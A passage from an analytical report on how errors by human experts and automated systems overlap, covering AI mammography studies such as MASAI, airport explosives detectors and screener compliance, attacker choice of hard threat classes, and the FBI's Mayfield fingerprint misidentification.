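Manisha Bahl of Massachusetts General Hospital and colleagues ran a related Lunit system on the screening examinations of 224 women who later had interval cancers. The examinations used tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography. Radiologists had read all of them as clear, but the AI correctly located 73 of the cancers (32.6%), according to the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Catches One-Third of Interval Breast Cancers Missed at Screening*. The cancers it located tended to be larger and were more likely to have spread to the lymph nodes, so they were not just trivial findings.

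This is good evidence of diversity, but the same system located 84.4% of 334 cancers that radiologists had detected. Its miss rates on the two groups are almost the same as those in Seoul.

| AI system | AI misses, cancers radiologists found | AI misses, cancers radiologists missed |
|---|---|---|
| Lunit, second cancers in Seoul | 15.6% | 68.7% |
| Lunit, tomosynthesis (Bahl) | 15.6% | 67.4% |
| Transpara 1.7, Norway | 12.9% | 55.0% |
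| Transpara 2.1, Norway | 6.5% | 55.5% |

The Norwegian figures come from *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. Here a miss means the AI did not give the examination its highest score, 10. This test is more lenient than Bahl's because an examination can score 10 for a harmless feature elsewhere in the breast.

The newer version of Transpara missed half as many of the cancers that radiologists detect at screening as the older version did, but it did no better on interval cancers. An evaluator who looked only at overall sensitivity would see clear progress, but the new version would add nothing for the women whom radiologists had wrongly cleared. The Norwegian researchers also found that several AI systems perform almost equally well on Norwegian mammograms, and suggest that AI working alone may be near its maximum accuracy. Tumours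 that are invisible on mammograms would create such a limit, because they would affect every system that reads the same images.

False alarms also overlap, but only partly. Bahl's team found that the AI flagged 14.1% of the healthy women whom radiologists had cleared and 26.8% of those they had needlessly recalled. In Seoul, the AI raised 28 false alarms among 454 women without a second cancer, and radiologists had judged 25 of those 28 mammograms negative.

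These additional alarms limit the value of using AI to find interval cancers. If 1.8 in 1,000 screened women have an interval cancer, Bahl's system would find about 0.6 of those 1.8 cancers. Among the same 1,000 women, at the same threshold, it would flag about 140 healthy women whom radiologists had cleared, or more than 200 for each additional cancer found. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the AI would also find fewer of the cancers.

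### Cancers that only one party misses

van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, looked for differences between the cancers that people and AI miss. They searched 1,829 examinations from six European institutions and selected 26 cancers on which the AI and at least one radiologist had disagreed. The 15 that the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for the 11 that a radiologist missed.

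Fourteen radiologists then examined the 26 cancers again. They judged the cancers in the radiologist-missed group very likely to be malignant in 32.5% of their ratings, compared with 19.5% for the AI-missed group. Van Winkel and colleagues suggest that radiologists had often overlooked suspicious tumours, while the AI had more often scored visible ones too low. If so, the AI could be useful to radiologists, who might readily recognise a large, suspicious tumour once the AI marked it.

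The sample only weakly supports a general rule. Ten of the 11 cancers in the radiologist-missed group came from one centre, in Padua, and a cancer could be included in that group even if only one reader had missed it. The researchers also chose only cases where the radiologists and the system disagreed, so their data cannot show how often both miss the same cancer.

A study at Strasbourg University Hospital, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, found a similar difference in size. The cancers its AI missed averaged 10.4 mm, compared with 16.2 mm for those radiologists missed, but the groups contained only 8 and 15 cancers. The paper also discusses research by Woo and colleagues (2025), whose AI system missed 14% of invasive cancers, mainly small tumours masked by dense tissue. Radiologists who reviewed the missed cancers judged about 62% detectable.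 Looking for a known cancer is easier than screening, so radiologists would probably detect fewer in practice.

In Seoul, 68% of the women whose cancers only the radiologists found had had part of a breast removed, compared with 41% of those whose cancers only the AI found. Jung and colleagues suggest that scars from this surgery may have interfered with the AI's detection, since it was designed for general screening. The AI alone found eight lobular cancers, which are often subtle on a mammogram, and the radiologists alone found one. However, the overall difference in cancer types between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.056).

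### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence about AI in routine screening comes from the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues in January 2026, reports the final results. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, gives the cancer detection rates.

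| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support reduced the radiologists' screen-reading workload by 44%. There were 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (ratio of rates 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance that an increase of less than 20% would be acceptable, and the upper confidence limit was an 18% increase. The trial therefore showed that AI-supported reading was not unacceptably worse on this measure, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

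The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant, but most of it came from additional detections. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Without the additional detections, the same fall in interval cancers would have raised sensitivity by about 2 points instead of almost 7. Many of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may help some women, but others may have had cancers that would never have harmed them.

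Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that sensitivity in extremely dense breasts was 71.1% with AI support and 60% without it. Tumours are hardest to see in these breasts, and even with AI support, sensitivity remained below the average for all women.

#### One reader for cases with low scores

In MASAI, the AI (Transpara 1.7) scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. If workload is the number of readings, a 44% reduction means about 12% of mammograms got a second reading.

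Using one human reader instead of two for mammograms that the AI scores as low risk saves a great deal of work, but it removes the second reader from the cancers that the AI has underrated. If those cancers are also harder for people, the single reader will miss a larger share of them than of cancers overall. The lack of AI marks could add to these misses, as missing prompts seem to have done in the ImageChecker studies.

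In the Norwegian data, Transpara 1.7 gave 12.9% of screen-detected cancers a score below 10. If the same share held for the 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women that standard reading found in MASAI, about 0.65 per 1,000 would depend on a single reader. If that reader missed a quarter of them, routing would lose about 0.16 cancers per 1,000, far fewer than the overall gain of 1.4 per 1,000 from AI-supported reading. Transpara 2.1 would halve the number of cancers that depend on a single reader, although it is no better at recognising interval cancers.

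#### What the trial can say about shared errors

MASAI tested a whole procedure, in which the AI both decided how many people would read a mammogram and showed them where to look. Any harm from shared errors did not outweigh the benefits by enough to raise interval cancers beyond the agreed limit, but we cannot infer from this result how strongly the errors were correlated. The 82 interval cancers in the AI group could include many that the AI scored low and the single reader then missed, as well as cancers that the AI marked correctly and radiologists dismissed, or tumours that had not yet appeared.

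Even a breakdown of those 82 by AI score would not separate shared difficulty from the AI's influence on the readers. Researchers could better separate the two by running the AI afterwards on the standard group's mammograms and comparing its results with the original readings, which it could not have influenced. With 93 interval cancers and more than 250 cancers detected at screening, this would give an ordinary screening population a table like the one from Seoul.

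### AI as an independent reader

ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, compared different combinations of readers on the same women. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that for every 100 cancers two radiologists detected, one radiologist and the AI detected 104, and the AI alone detected 98. The AI was therefore at least as useful to a radiologist as a second radiologist was. But adding the radiologist to the AI increased detection by only about 6%, which suggests that the two mostly find the same cancers. These ratios exclude cancers that every reader missed, so they cannot be used to estimate how often the readers fail together.

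AI-STREAM, a prospective study in South Korea, tested AI support for radiologists working without a second reader. Radiologists detected 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without it, and the recall rate did not change significantly. According to the review, these results should not be averaged with MASAI's, because in MASAI the AI also replaced one of the two readers for most women.

### Sending the AI's uncertain cases to radiologists

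MASAI used the suspicion score to assign readers. In *AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident* (Radiology, 2025), Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands used a second measure, the AI's uncertainty about its own score. If the uncertainty is low, the AI alone decides whether to recall the woman. Otherwise, two radiologists read the mammogram.

The best of the eight uncertainty measures they tested was entropy, which for a yes-or-no question with probability p of cancer is

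−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This equals 1 when p is 50% and falls to 0 as p approaches 0% or 100%. The researchers applied it to the most suspicious region of each mammogram. They used half of 41,469 past examinations from Utrecht to set the thresholds and the other half to test the procedure.

RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) reports that the AI decided 38.1% of the examinations alone and the other 61.9% went to radiologists. This hybrid strategy detected 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 for standard double reading, with almost identical recall rates. According to *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy*, an AI that decided every case and matched the radiologists' detection rate would have recalled 52.8 women per 1,000 instead of about 24.

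The AI performed worse on the cases it was uncertain about. A randomly chosen cancer scored higher than a randomly chosen healthy case 96% of the time when the AI was certain, but 87% when it was uncertain. Verboom told Allegretto in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* that radiologists also made more mistakes on the uncertain examinations. Dense breasts were more common in this group, and dense tissue makes tumours harder for both radiologists and AI to detect.

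Sending these cases to radiologists was still reasonable, because they were more sensitive than the AI on these cases at the same specificity. Routing makes sense if the reader does better than the machine on the cases handed over, even if the reader does worse on them than usual. The procedure saved work, but it didn't detect more cancers than the radiologists had already found, because these cases were difficult for them too.

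When the AI is certain, no person looks at the mammogram, so any cancer it classifies as normal goes undetected until the next screening round or until symptoms appear. Among the cancers that radiologists had detected, the AI classified only one as normal with certainty. One of the two original radiologists had also read that mammogram as normal, and the woman was recalled only because the other disagreed. On the examinations where the AI was certain, its sensitivity was 85.4%, compared with 88.9% for two radiologists. The difference was not statistically significant, but these examinations included only about 77 cancers, too few to rule out a real loss of sensitivity.

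The study used past readings, so it could not show how radiologists would behave if they no longer read most of the easier cases. The reading time saved might be less than 38%, since the remaining mammograms could take longer to read.

### Second readers who rejected correct marks

In the Strasbourg study, a second reader saw the first reader's marks before making the final decision. The researchers used mammograms from 220 women, with 95 cancers among them. For each of four second readers, they randomly chose whether the marks on a woman's mammogram came from an AI system, Breast-SlimView, or from one of five radiologists. They also randomly chose whether to tell the second reader the source.

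| Reading | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 83.6% | 71.5% | 74.0% |
| AI, then second reader | 85.2% | 79.5% | 80.8% |
| Radiologist alone | 84.3% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Radiologist, then second reader | 90.7% | 83.6% | 85.0% |

The figures of 85.2%, 79.5% and 80.8% describe the final decisions after a second reader had corrected some of the AI's errors, although the paper's abstract presents them as the AI's own results. The AI alone was considerably less specific. It raised many false alarms because the researchers had set its threshold to match the radiologists' sensitivity.

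The AI and the radiologists were about equally sensitive as first readers, but the final decisions missed more cancers when the AI went first. The reason seems to be that second readers dismissed correct marks from the AI, rather than that both readers overlooked the same cancers. The published percentages imply that the final decision missed the cancer in 29 of 196 readings when the AI went first, and in 16 of 172 when a radiologist did. In 13 of the 29, the second reader dismissed a correct mark from the AI, while no second reader dismissed a correct mark from a radiologist.

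Without those 13 dismissals, the results are similar. Both parties missed the cancer in 16 of the 196 AI-first readings (8.2%) and in 16 of the 172 radiologist-first readings (9.3%). The whole disadvantage in sensitivity therefore came from second readers who rejected correct marks. The joint misses still reflect both shared difficulty and the first reading's influence on the second reader.

Second readers had good reason to be sceptical of the AI. The odds of a correct final decision, adjusted for whether the first reader was right, were about twice as high when the AI read first, mainly because second readers rejected its false alarms. They also corrected more first-reader errors when they knew the source of the marks (19.1% compared with 13.6%). However, they rejected 63% of the AI's false marks on large calcium deposits but only 21% of those on harmless masses, which can look more like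 cancer.

The researchers suggest that many false alarms, or boxes that fitted the tumours poorly, may have led readers to dismiss correct marks. They also cite evidence from ScreenTrustCAD that radiologists in consensus meetings gave the AI's flags less weight than a colleague's. A higher threshold might make the AI's marks more credible, but it would leave more cancers unmarked. They estimate that, at the threshold they used and with 6 cancers per 1,000 women, AI-first reading would recall 208 women per 1,000, compared with 168 when a radiologist read first.

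## Explosives detection in airport baggage

An airport screener and an explosives detector examine the same X-ray scan but use different information from it, so the detector may do well on bags that screeners find hard. In breast screening, by contrast, the radiologist and the AI look for the same tumour in the same image, so a faint tumour is hard for both.

### Shape and material

Screeners recognise most threats by their shape and parts. A complete bomb has a power source, a trigger, a detonator and an explosive charge, usually joined by wires. According to *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), published by the Zurich security research centre CASRA, screeners can learn to spot these parts through computer-based training. A bare explosive has none of the other parts and often looks like a harmless lump of organic material, so even well-trained screeners find it difficult to recognise.

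An explosives detector estimates what the objects in a bag are made of. The National Academies' *Bulk Explosives Detection* defines such equipment as any device that remotely senses a physical or chemical property of an object to find a hidden explosive. The absence of a trigger or wires should affect this measurement much less than it affects a screener's judgement. Harmless materials with properties similar to those of explosives can set off the alarm, but a person can often recognise them by their shape. According to CASRA, newer programs that look for guns and knives work from shape. Their errors may therefore overlap more with the screener's.

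Different physical principles make it plausible that the screener and the detector miss different explosives, but a poor scan can hamper both. To measure how often their misses overlap, researchers would have to run a real detector and unaided screeners on the same bags. Schwaninger's group has mostly studied how screeners respond to simulated detectors whose error rates the researchers set, so these experiments do not measure how often people and real detectors miss the same explosive.

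### Who decides about an alarmed bag

When a detector raises an alarm, it can draw a red frame around the suspicious area, and the screener then decides whether the bag needs a secondary search. Alternatively, the airport can automatically send every bag that triggers an alarm to the secondary search, where another officer opens it or tests it for traces of explosive.

The choice between advice and automatic diversion determines whether diversity prevents misses. With advice, a screener can clear a bag that the detector correctly flagged, so a bomb gets through whenever the screener decides wrongly. Automatic diversion follows the either rule. Screeners still inspect the bags that raise no alarm, so a bomb escapes the first check only if both the detector and the screener miss it.

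For checked luggage, the detector examines every bag first, and people inspect only those that raise an alarm (CASRA, 2026). A bomb therefore passes this stage if either the machine or the person fails, and a person who is good at finding what the machine misses can't help, because they never see those bags. People contribute by clearing false alarms, and better images help them do this without clearing real bombs. In an experiment with 51 professional screeners, decisions were better with three-dimensional images than with two-dimensional images of the same quality.

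*Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments with screeners from two international airports. The screeners worked with a detector that advised them, a detector that diverted bags automatically, or no detector. Experienced screeners were good at finding complete bombs without help, and the detector improved only their detection of bare explosives. Screeners with less than a year's experience found more of both when they had the detector. Automatic diversion led to better detection than advice or no detector, but caused slightly more false alarms.

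Yanik Sterchi's doctoral thesis, *Human factors in X-ray image inspection of passenger Baggage* (2019), which appears to describe the same experiments, reports that detection of bare explosives improved only when screeners could not overrule the alarm. The detector's advice was therefore least useful for the threat that screeners most needed help with. A screener can confirm an alarm on a complete bomb by finding its wires or trigger, but a bare explosive still looks harmless after the alarm has marked it.

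### What false alarms did to compliance

Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 airport screeners on simulated cabin bags containing guns, knives, complete bombs or bare explosives. They compared three simulated advisory detectors. The first resembled equipment then in use, the second had fewer false alarms but missed more explosives, and the third represented a detector like the first, switched on for only a quarter of bags. The figures below come from CASRA's 2021 account. The hit rate is the share of explosives that set off an alarm, and compliance is the share of all alarms, true or false, after which the screener judged the bag to contain a threat.

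| Simulated detector | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that were true | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like current equipment | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| On for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

The rate at which screeners followed alarms closely matched the share of alarms that were true. They followed the first and third detectors' alarms about equally often, even though the two detectors had very different hit rates. Psychologists call the tendency to ignore alarms after many false ones the cry-wolf effect.

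The harm it did depended on the type of threat. Screeners found 79% to 88% of complete bombs, even with the detector that alarmed on only 21% of them. The first detector alarmed on 86% of bare explosives, but screeners ignored about half of those alarms, so the alarms they followed caught only about 43% of bare explosives. Even if screeners had also found every bare explosive that the detector missed, they would have caught no more than about 57%. Automatic diversion would have sent at least 86% to the secondary search.

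On these figures, a weaker detector can be better than a stronger one if nobody can overrule it. With automatic diversion, the second detector would have stopped at least 60% of bare explosives, more than the first could achieve when its alarms were only advisory, and with a quarter as many false alarms.

Screeners followed true alarms more often than false ones. They cleared most of the first detector's many false alarms, so only slightly more harmless bags went to the secondary search than when screeners worked without a detector. This is the main argument for treating alarms as advice, because an airport can't search 20% of all bags. But CASRA cites simulations suggesting that a checkpoint could test 5% of bags for explosive traces without extra staff. It recommends that when fewer than half of alarms are true, airports either instruct screeners to send every alarmed bag to the secondary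 search or divert those bags automatically.

Nearly all checkpoints fall below that level. CASRA estimates that 1% to 2% of images at a checkpoint contain real or simulated explosives, including those airports add to test staff. If 1% do and the first detector has its usual error rates, only about 4% of its alarms will be true. Searching every alarmed bag is still worthwhile if missing an explosive is more than about 23 times as bad as searching a bag needlessly, and it is surely far worse than that. Screeners who follow alarms only as often as the alarms are true therefore search far too few of these bags.

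### Harder images

In *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, Huegli (also spelled Hügli), Merks and Schwaninger (2022) next tested whether the detector helps more when the screener's task is harder. They analysed the results of 98 screeners at one airport, who had been randomly assigned to three groups. All the guns, knives and bombs in the test were inside electronic devices. One group saw the devices in separate trays without a detector, another saw them in trays with a detector's advice, and the third saw them inside packed bags with a detector's advice. The simulated detector marked 12 of the 16 bombs and raised 34 false alarms, so about a quarter of its alarms were correct.

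Screeners found guns more often than knives, and knives more often than bombs. The detector affected only bomb detection. The two groups of screeners with its advice found more bombs in the trays than screeners without it, but both did worse than the detector alone.

The first three rows of the table below come from the published results. The other rows combine those results with the detector's error rates to compare advice with automatic diversion. This comparison assumes that screeners would treat bags that don't set off the alarm the same way under either procedure, and that the secondary search would find every bomb.

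| | Devices in trays | Devices in packed bags |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms followed | 58% | 46% |
| False alarms followed | 13% | 8% |
| Bombs found when the detector gave no alarm | 40% | 18% |
| Bombs found with advice | 54% | 39% |
| Bombs found with automatic diversion | 85% | 80% |
| Harmless items searched with advice | 9% | 3.5% |
| Harmless items searched with automatic diversion | 18% | 13% |

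For packed bags, automatic diversion would have doubled the share of bombs found but nearly quadrupled the number of harmless bags searched. All the additional bombs found would have been ones that the detector had marked but the screeners had cleared. About one in six of the alarmed packed bags that screeners cleared contained a bomb. That share would be much lower at a checkpoint, where bombs are rare.

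Huegli and colleagues attribute the low detection of unmarked bombs to over-reliance on the detector. Their data do not establish this, because the researchers analysed reliance only in the two groups with a detector, and the four unmarked bombs could simply have been hard to see. The evidence is weaker still for packed bags, because no group judged them without a detector. For the same reason, the experiment cannot support the researchers' conclusion that the detector helped only when devices were screened separately.

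The results on marked bombs are more conclusive, because a screener who clears a correctly marked bomb has clearly failed to use the detector's information. The screeners' trust in the detector, as measured by a questionnaire, did not correlate significantly with how often they followed its alarms.

### Alarms in the wrong place

A later experiment shows that the cry-wolf effect is not inevitable. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) analysed the results of 99 screeners who had a detector's advice. The detector marked 75% of the bombs, and 48 of its 80 alarms were true. The screeners found 90% to 93% of the bombs. Even if they found every bomb the detector marked, they must also have found at least 60% of those it missed.

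These were complete bombs and were not confined to electronic devices. The experiment differed from the 2022 one in both how recognisable the bombs were and how often the alarms were correct, so we can't tell which mattered more. But it confirms that people can catch many of the bombs a detector misses when those bombs have parts they recognise.

The experiment's main purpose was to study miscues, in which the detector marks a harmless area while a gun or knife lies elsewhere in the bag. For one group of screeners, all 32 wrong alarms were on harmless bags; for a second, all were miscues; and for a third, half were miscues. The share of knives found was about 8 percentage points lower in the two groups with miscues than in the group without them. The effect on guns, which are easier to see, was smaller and less consistent. Screeners may miss weapons after a miscue because they stop searching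 once they have dealt with the marked area.

A detector for one kind of threat can make people worse at finding another. Hügli and Schwaninger (2025), in *Effects of False Alarms and Miscues of Explosive Detection Systems*, recommend clearly instructing screeners to inspect the whole image after an alarm. Automatically diverting the bag to a secondary search offers further protection, because that search may find a knife even if the explosives alarm was wrong. Detectors for guns and knives could also help, but they will produce miscues too. CASRA's *Experiment on how APIDS affect image analysis* (2025) describes an eye-tracking study of how such detectors change where screeners look, but the results are not yet available.

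### When an opponent chooses the case

The joint failure rates in the earlier sections were averages over the case mix. An average suits breast screening, because where a tumour grows does not depend on what the radiologist and the AI both tend to miss. It is less suitable for baggage screening, because an attacker may deliberately choose a threat that the screener and the machine are both likely to miss.

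Suppose the attacker can produce any class of threat in a set R and knows how often each class gets past both the screener and the detector. If their errors are independent within each class, the average Σ p(x) h(x) m(x) gives way to

**P(both fail) = max h(x)·m(x), over all x in R.**

The case mix p(x) drops out because it no longer matters how common a class is. In the first section's example of easy and hard cases, joint failure rises from 2.5% to 25%, the rate for hard cases alone. The same calculation for the three machines compared there, all with an overall failure rate of 5.9%, shows how much more valuable diversity becomes against an opponent.

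| Machine | Both fail, average | Both fail, worst class |
|---|---|---|
| Weak where the reader is weak | 2.51% | 25% |
| Equally weak everywhere | 0.35% | 2.95% |
| Strong where the reader is weak | 0.11% | 0.5% |

Negative covariance, which is rare in software, would not be enough protection. Suppose one case in 1,000 belongs to a third class on which the reader and the last machine in the table always fail. Their average joint failure rate rises only from 0.11% to 0.21% and the covariance remains negative, but an attacker who discovers that class will succeed every time.

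The joint failure rate for the worst class is an upper limit, because real attackers have incomplete knowledge and limited means. If an attacker facing the first machine has an even chance of choosing a hard case over an easy one, joint failure is about 12.5%. Many airports test their screeners by inserting images of threats into scans of real bags, but the average score depends on the mix of threats in the image library rather than on what an attacker would choose. Security managers need results for each class, because improving the system on any class other than the worst does nothing against a fully informed attacker.

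Choosing detectors at random can reduce what an attacker gains from knowing the system. Suppose detector A misses 10% of one class of explosive and 50% of another, and detector B does the reverse. An attacker who knows which detector an airport uses can choose the class it misses half the time. If the airport picks a detector at random for each bag, each class gets through 30% of the time. Using both detectors on every bag would reduce this to 5% if their errors were independent within each class, but it would cost more and raise more false alarms.

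Randomly switching a single detector off is different, because it reduces detection of every class. CASRA suggests that using the detector on a quarter of bags could still deter attackers, because they could not predict when it would be on. It also suggests that an average hit rate of 60% might be enough, since terrorists have often chosen methods with a low risk of being caught. But an informed attacker with that preference would consider the chance of being caught with the chosen threat, which could be far below 60%, so the average may be a poor measure of deterrence.

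People may be especially valuable against threats nobody anticipated, because a screener can stop a bag that contains something unfamiliar without knowing what it is. Sterchi found that screeners could detect more novel threats by being more willing to call an object suspicious, and that those who were good at recognising everyday objects benefited more from doing so.

Some airports may soon give up part of this protection. In April 2026, the equipment maker Smiths Detection (2026) announced European certification for a program that detects prohibited items in cabin bags, and said it cleared the way for "alarm-only screening", in which people examine only the bags that raise an alarm. This would save a lot of work, but no screener would see the threats that the machine missed. With the last machine in the table, the failure rate for the worst class would rise from 0.5% to 6.4%, even if officers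 found every threat in the bags that raised an alarm. The worst class would also change from the cases people find hard to the ones they find easy.

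## Fingerprint and face searches that return look-alikes

An attacker can defeat airport security by choosing a threat that both the screener and the detector tend to miss. A database search can produce equally difficult cases without an attacker. When police look for the source of a crime-scene fingerprint, a computer compares it with millions of stored prints and returns the most similar ones. An examiner then decides whether any of them matches. If the true source is in the database, the right print will probably be on the list. If the source is not in the database, the list contains only wrong prints, and they are the wrong prints most likely to fool an examiner.

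Suppose one stored print in 100 million is similar enough to mislead an examiner. The probability that a search of N prints turns up at least one of these is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000,000)^N.

| Prints searched | Chance of at least one misleading look-alike |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001% |
| 1 million | 1% |
| 50 million | 39% |
| 470 million | 99% |

A larger database is also more likely to contain the true source. But a match found by searching needs more supporting evidence than the same match to someone the police already suspected. Suppose the print could have come from any of 500 million people, and one innocent person in 100 million would match it just as closely. About five innocent people would match, along with the true source, so the match alone gives each of them only a one-in-six chance of being the source. If other evidence had already given a suspect an even chance of being the source,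 the same match would make it almost certain that the print was theirs.

### The Mayfield misidentification

On 11 March 2004, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid and killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a plastic bag of detonators in a stolen van near one of the stations and sent images of fingerprints from the bag abroad through Interpol. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, 2006) describes how the FBI wrongly matched one of the prints to Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon.

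FBI examiner Terry Green marked seven features of the print and searched three databases. According to the Office of the Inspector General, the system held the prints of more than 47 million people, or about 470 million fingers. Each search returned up to 20 candidates. Mayfield's print, which was on file because police had arrested him as a teenager, ranked fourth on one of the lists. Green judged it a match and, as was normal practice, stopped comparing the other candidates. The true source, an Algerian named Ouhnane Daoud, was not in the database.

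John Massey, a retired examiner with 35 years' experience, verified the match, and Michael Wieners, the unit's head, reviewed it and agreed. The FBI put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance but found nothing that specifically linked him to the bombings. On 13 April, the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative. The FBI examiners did not ask why, and two days later they repeated that they were "absolutely confident".

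The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May as a material witness, and he spent two weeks in jail. On 19 May, a court-appointed fingerprint expert whom his own lawyers had selected also concluded that the print was his. The same day, the Spanish police told the FBI that they had identified the print as Daoud's. The FBI withdrew its identification on 24 May and apologised.

### What misled the examiners

Fingerprint examiners compare the points where a ridge ends or splits. Ten of the points that Green used to match the print to Mayfield were among those that other FBI examiners later used to match it to Daoud. The inspectors found no systematic study of how often two people's prints are this similar. In published anecdotes, two people's prints had shared no more than eight or nine points, even when someone had cropped the prints to hide the differences. But if only one print in 10 billion were a misleading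 look-alike, a search of 470 million would still find one almost 5% of the time.

The computer had worked as intended. The inspectors concluded that such a search is designed to find the prints "most likely to confuse an examiner". They also interviewed Ken Smith, who had spent 14 years on a board that investigated complaints of false identifications. He had encountered 25 to 30 of them, and all but one involved a candidate from a computer search. This suggests that searches are especially risky, but not how much riskier, because Smith did not say what share of all identifications begin with a search.

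After Green found ten real similarities, he began to see others that were not there. He charted 15 matching points, but five did not correspond to anything in Daoud's print. After he saw Mayfield's print, he also changed his interpretation of five of the seven points he had marked for the computer. Daoud's print later showed that he had been right the first time about four of those five. The inspectors called this circular reasoning, because Green was using Mayfield's print to decide what the blurred print from the bag contained.

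The examiners also gave weight to tiny details such as the shapes of pores, none of which matched Daoud's print. They explained away the differences too. The upper left part of the print from the bag didn't match Mayfield's at all, and Green decided that it came from a separate touch, possibly by another person, although most of the usual signs of one were missing.

Some members of an international panel that the FBI convened blamed the error on excessive faith in the computer. The inspectors disagreed, because the computer had ranked Mayfield only fourth and Green had searched at least seven other prints from Madrid without declaring a match. Automation bias therefore explains little of this error, and the search contributed to it by giving Green an unusually difficult comparison.

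### Why four examiners agreed

Green, Massey, Wieners and the court's expert all accepted the false match. All four judged the same pair of prints, which a computer had selected for its similarity, so their agreement did not give the very strong protection that four checks would give if experienced examiners made mistakes at random. Eckhardt and Lee's result for separately written programs also applies to these examiners.

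Suppose one comparison in 1,000 involves a misleading look-alike, each examiner has an 80% chance of accepting it, and examiners make no other false matches. A single examiner then makes a false match in 0.08% of comparisons. Four examiners working separately all make the same false match in 0.1% × 0.8⁴, or 0.041%. The three extra checks roughly halve the errors, whereas multiplying the four error rates would give less than one error in a trillion comparisons.

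The actual checks were weaker than this, because the examiners did not work separately. Massey knew that Green had already declared a match. Wieners did not do a complete examination, and he told the inspectors that his respect for the other two had biased his review. He also said that he had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier since taking charge of his unit in 2001, although the unit had made thousands of identifications. Either the first examiners were very careful or the verifiers seldom objected, but we cannot tell which from the record.

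The inspectors found too little evidence to blame the verification procedure. Massey declined to be interviewed, and they thought it significant that the court's expert, who had no FBI colleagues to contradict, had reached the same conclusion as the FBI. That argument is weak because the expert also knew the FBI's answer. He later recalled that after he found eight matching points, his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification".

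Two other FBI examiners had looked at the prints informally and noticed differences, but their doubts did not affect the result. One found the comparison too difficult to complete in the time he had. The other was concerned about the upper left part and did not think it was a separate touch, but he also ran out of time and may have mentioned his concerns only in passing.

The Spanish examiners may have avoided the error partly because they used a different method. According to a prosecutor's notes, Wieners said that the Spanish examiners had not considered the tiny details, and he took this as a sign of less expertise. Those details turned out to be spurious, so ignoring them helped. The Spanish police also found a better candidate, Daoud. When FBI examiners compared the print with his, three of them each charted about 20 points of similarity.

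The FBI examiners did not know when they made the match that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute, but they had learned both facts by the time the Spanish objected. The inspectors concluded that this information probably made the examiners less willing to reconsider the match, but that the similarity of the prints and the laboratory's overconfidence mattered more.

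### The reforms

FBI review teams recommended that examiners document the features they relied on and any differences they had explained away. The laboratory said it would adopt all of the teams' recommendations. The inspectors made others of their own:

- Examiners should record what they see in the crime-scene print before they look at a candidate's.
- The laboratory should introduce blind verification, in which the second examiner does not know the first one's conclusion.
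- An examiner who explains away a difference should be as certain of the explanation as of the match.
- If another laboratory disagrees, examiners new to the case should repeat the whole comparison.

Green's changed interpretations are good evidence for the rule about recording features first. The inspectors doubted that a fixed minimum number of matching points would have prevented the error. Many advocates of a minimum favour 12 points, but Green believed he had found 15.

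A look-alike remains just as similar when examiners record features first or don't see earlier conclusions. The inspectors came closest to addressing this problem when they recommended that the FBI review past cases in which it had identified a suspect from a single print found through a computer search. In those cases, there was no second print that could show the match was a coincidence.

### Candidate lists of faces

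Police and passport offices search for faces in much the same way. UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) explains that, unlike automated border gates, these systems return a "candidate list" of similar faces, and a person has to decide whether it includes the right one.

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, measured how well people do this. For each of several hundred passport applicants, commercial software searched more than a million Australian passport photographs and returned the eight most similar faces of other people. In half the trials, the researchers replaced the least similar of the eight with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had to pick out the applicant's photograph or say that it was not on the list.

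A group of 48 students and members of the public answered correctly on 47.6% of the lists. Passport staff who checked such lists at work did no better, at 48.1%, and those with more years of service were no more accurate. Answering "not on the list" every time would have scored 50% but caught no fraudulent applicants. Seven specialist facial examiners reached 69.1%. They missed the applicant about as often as the other groups but were much less likely to choose the wrong face.

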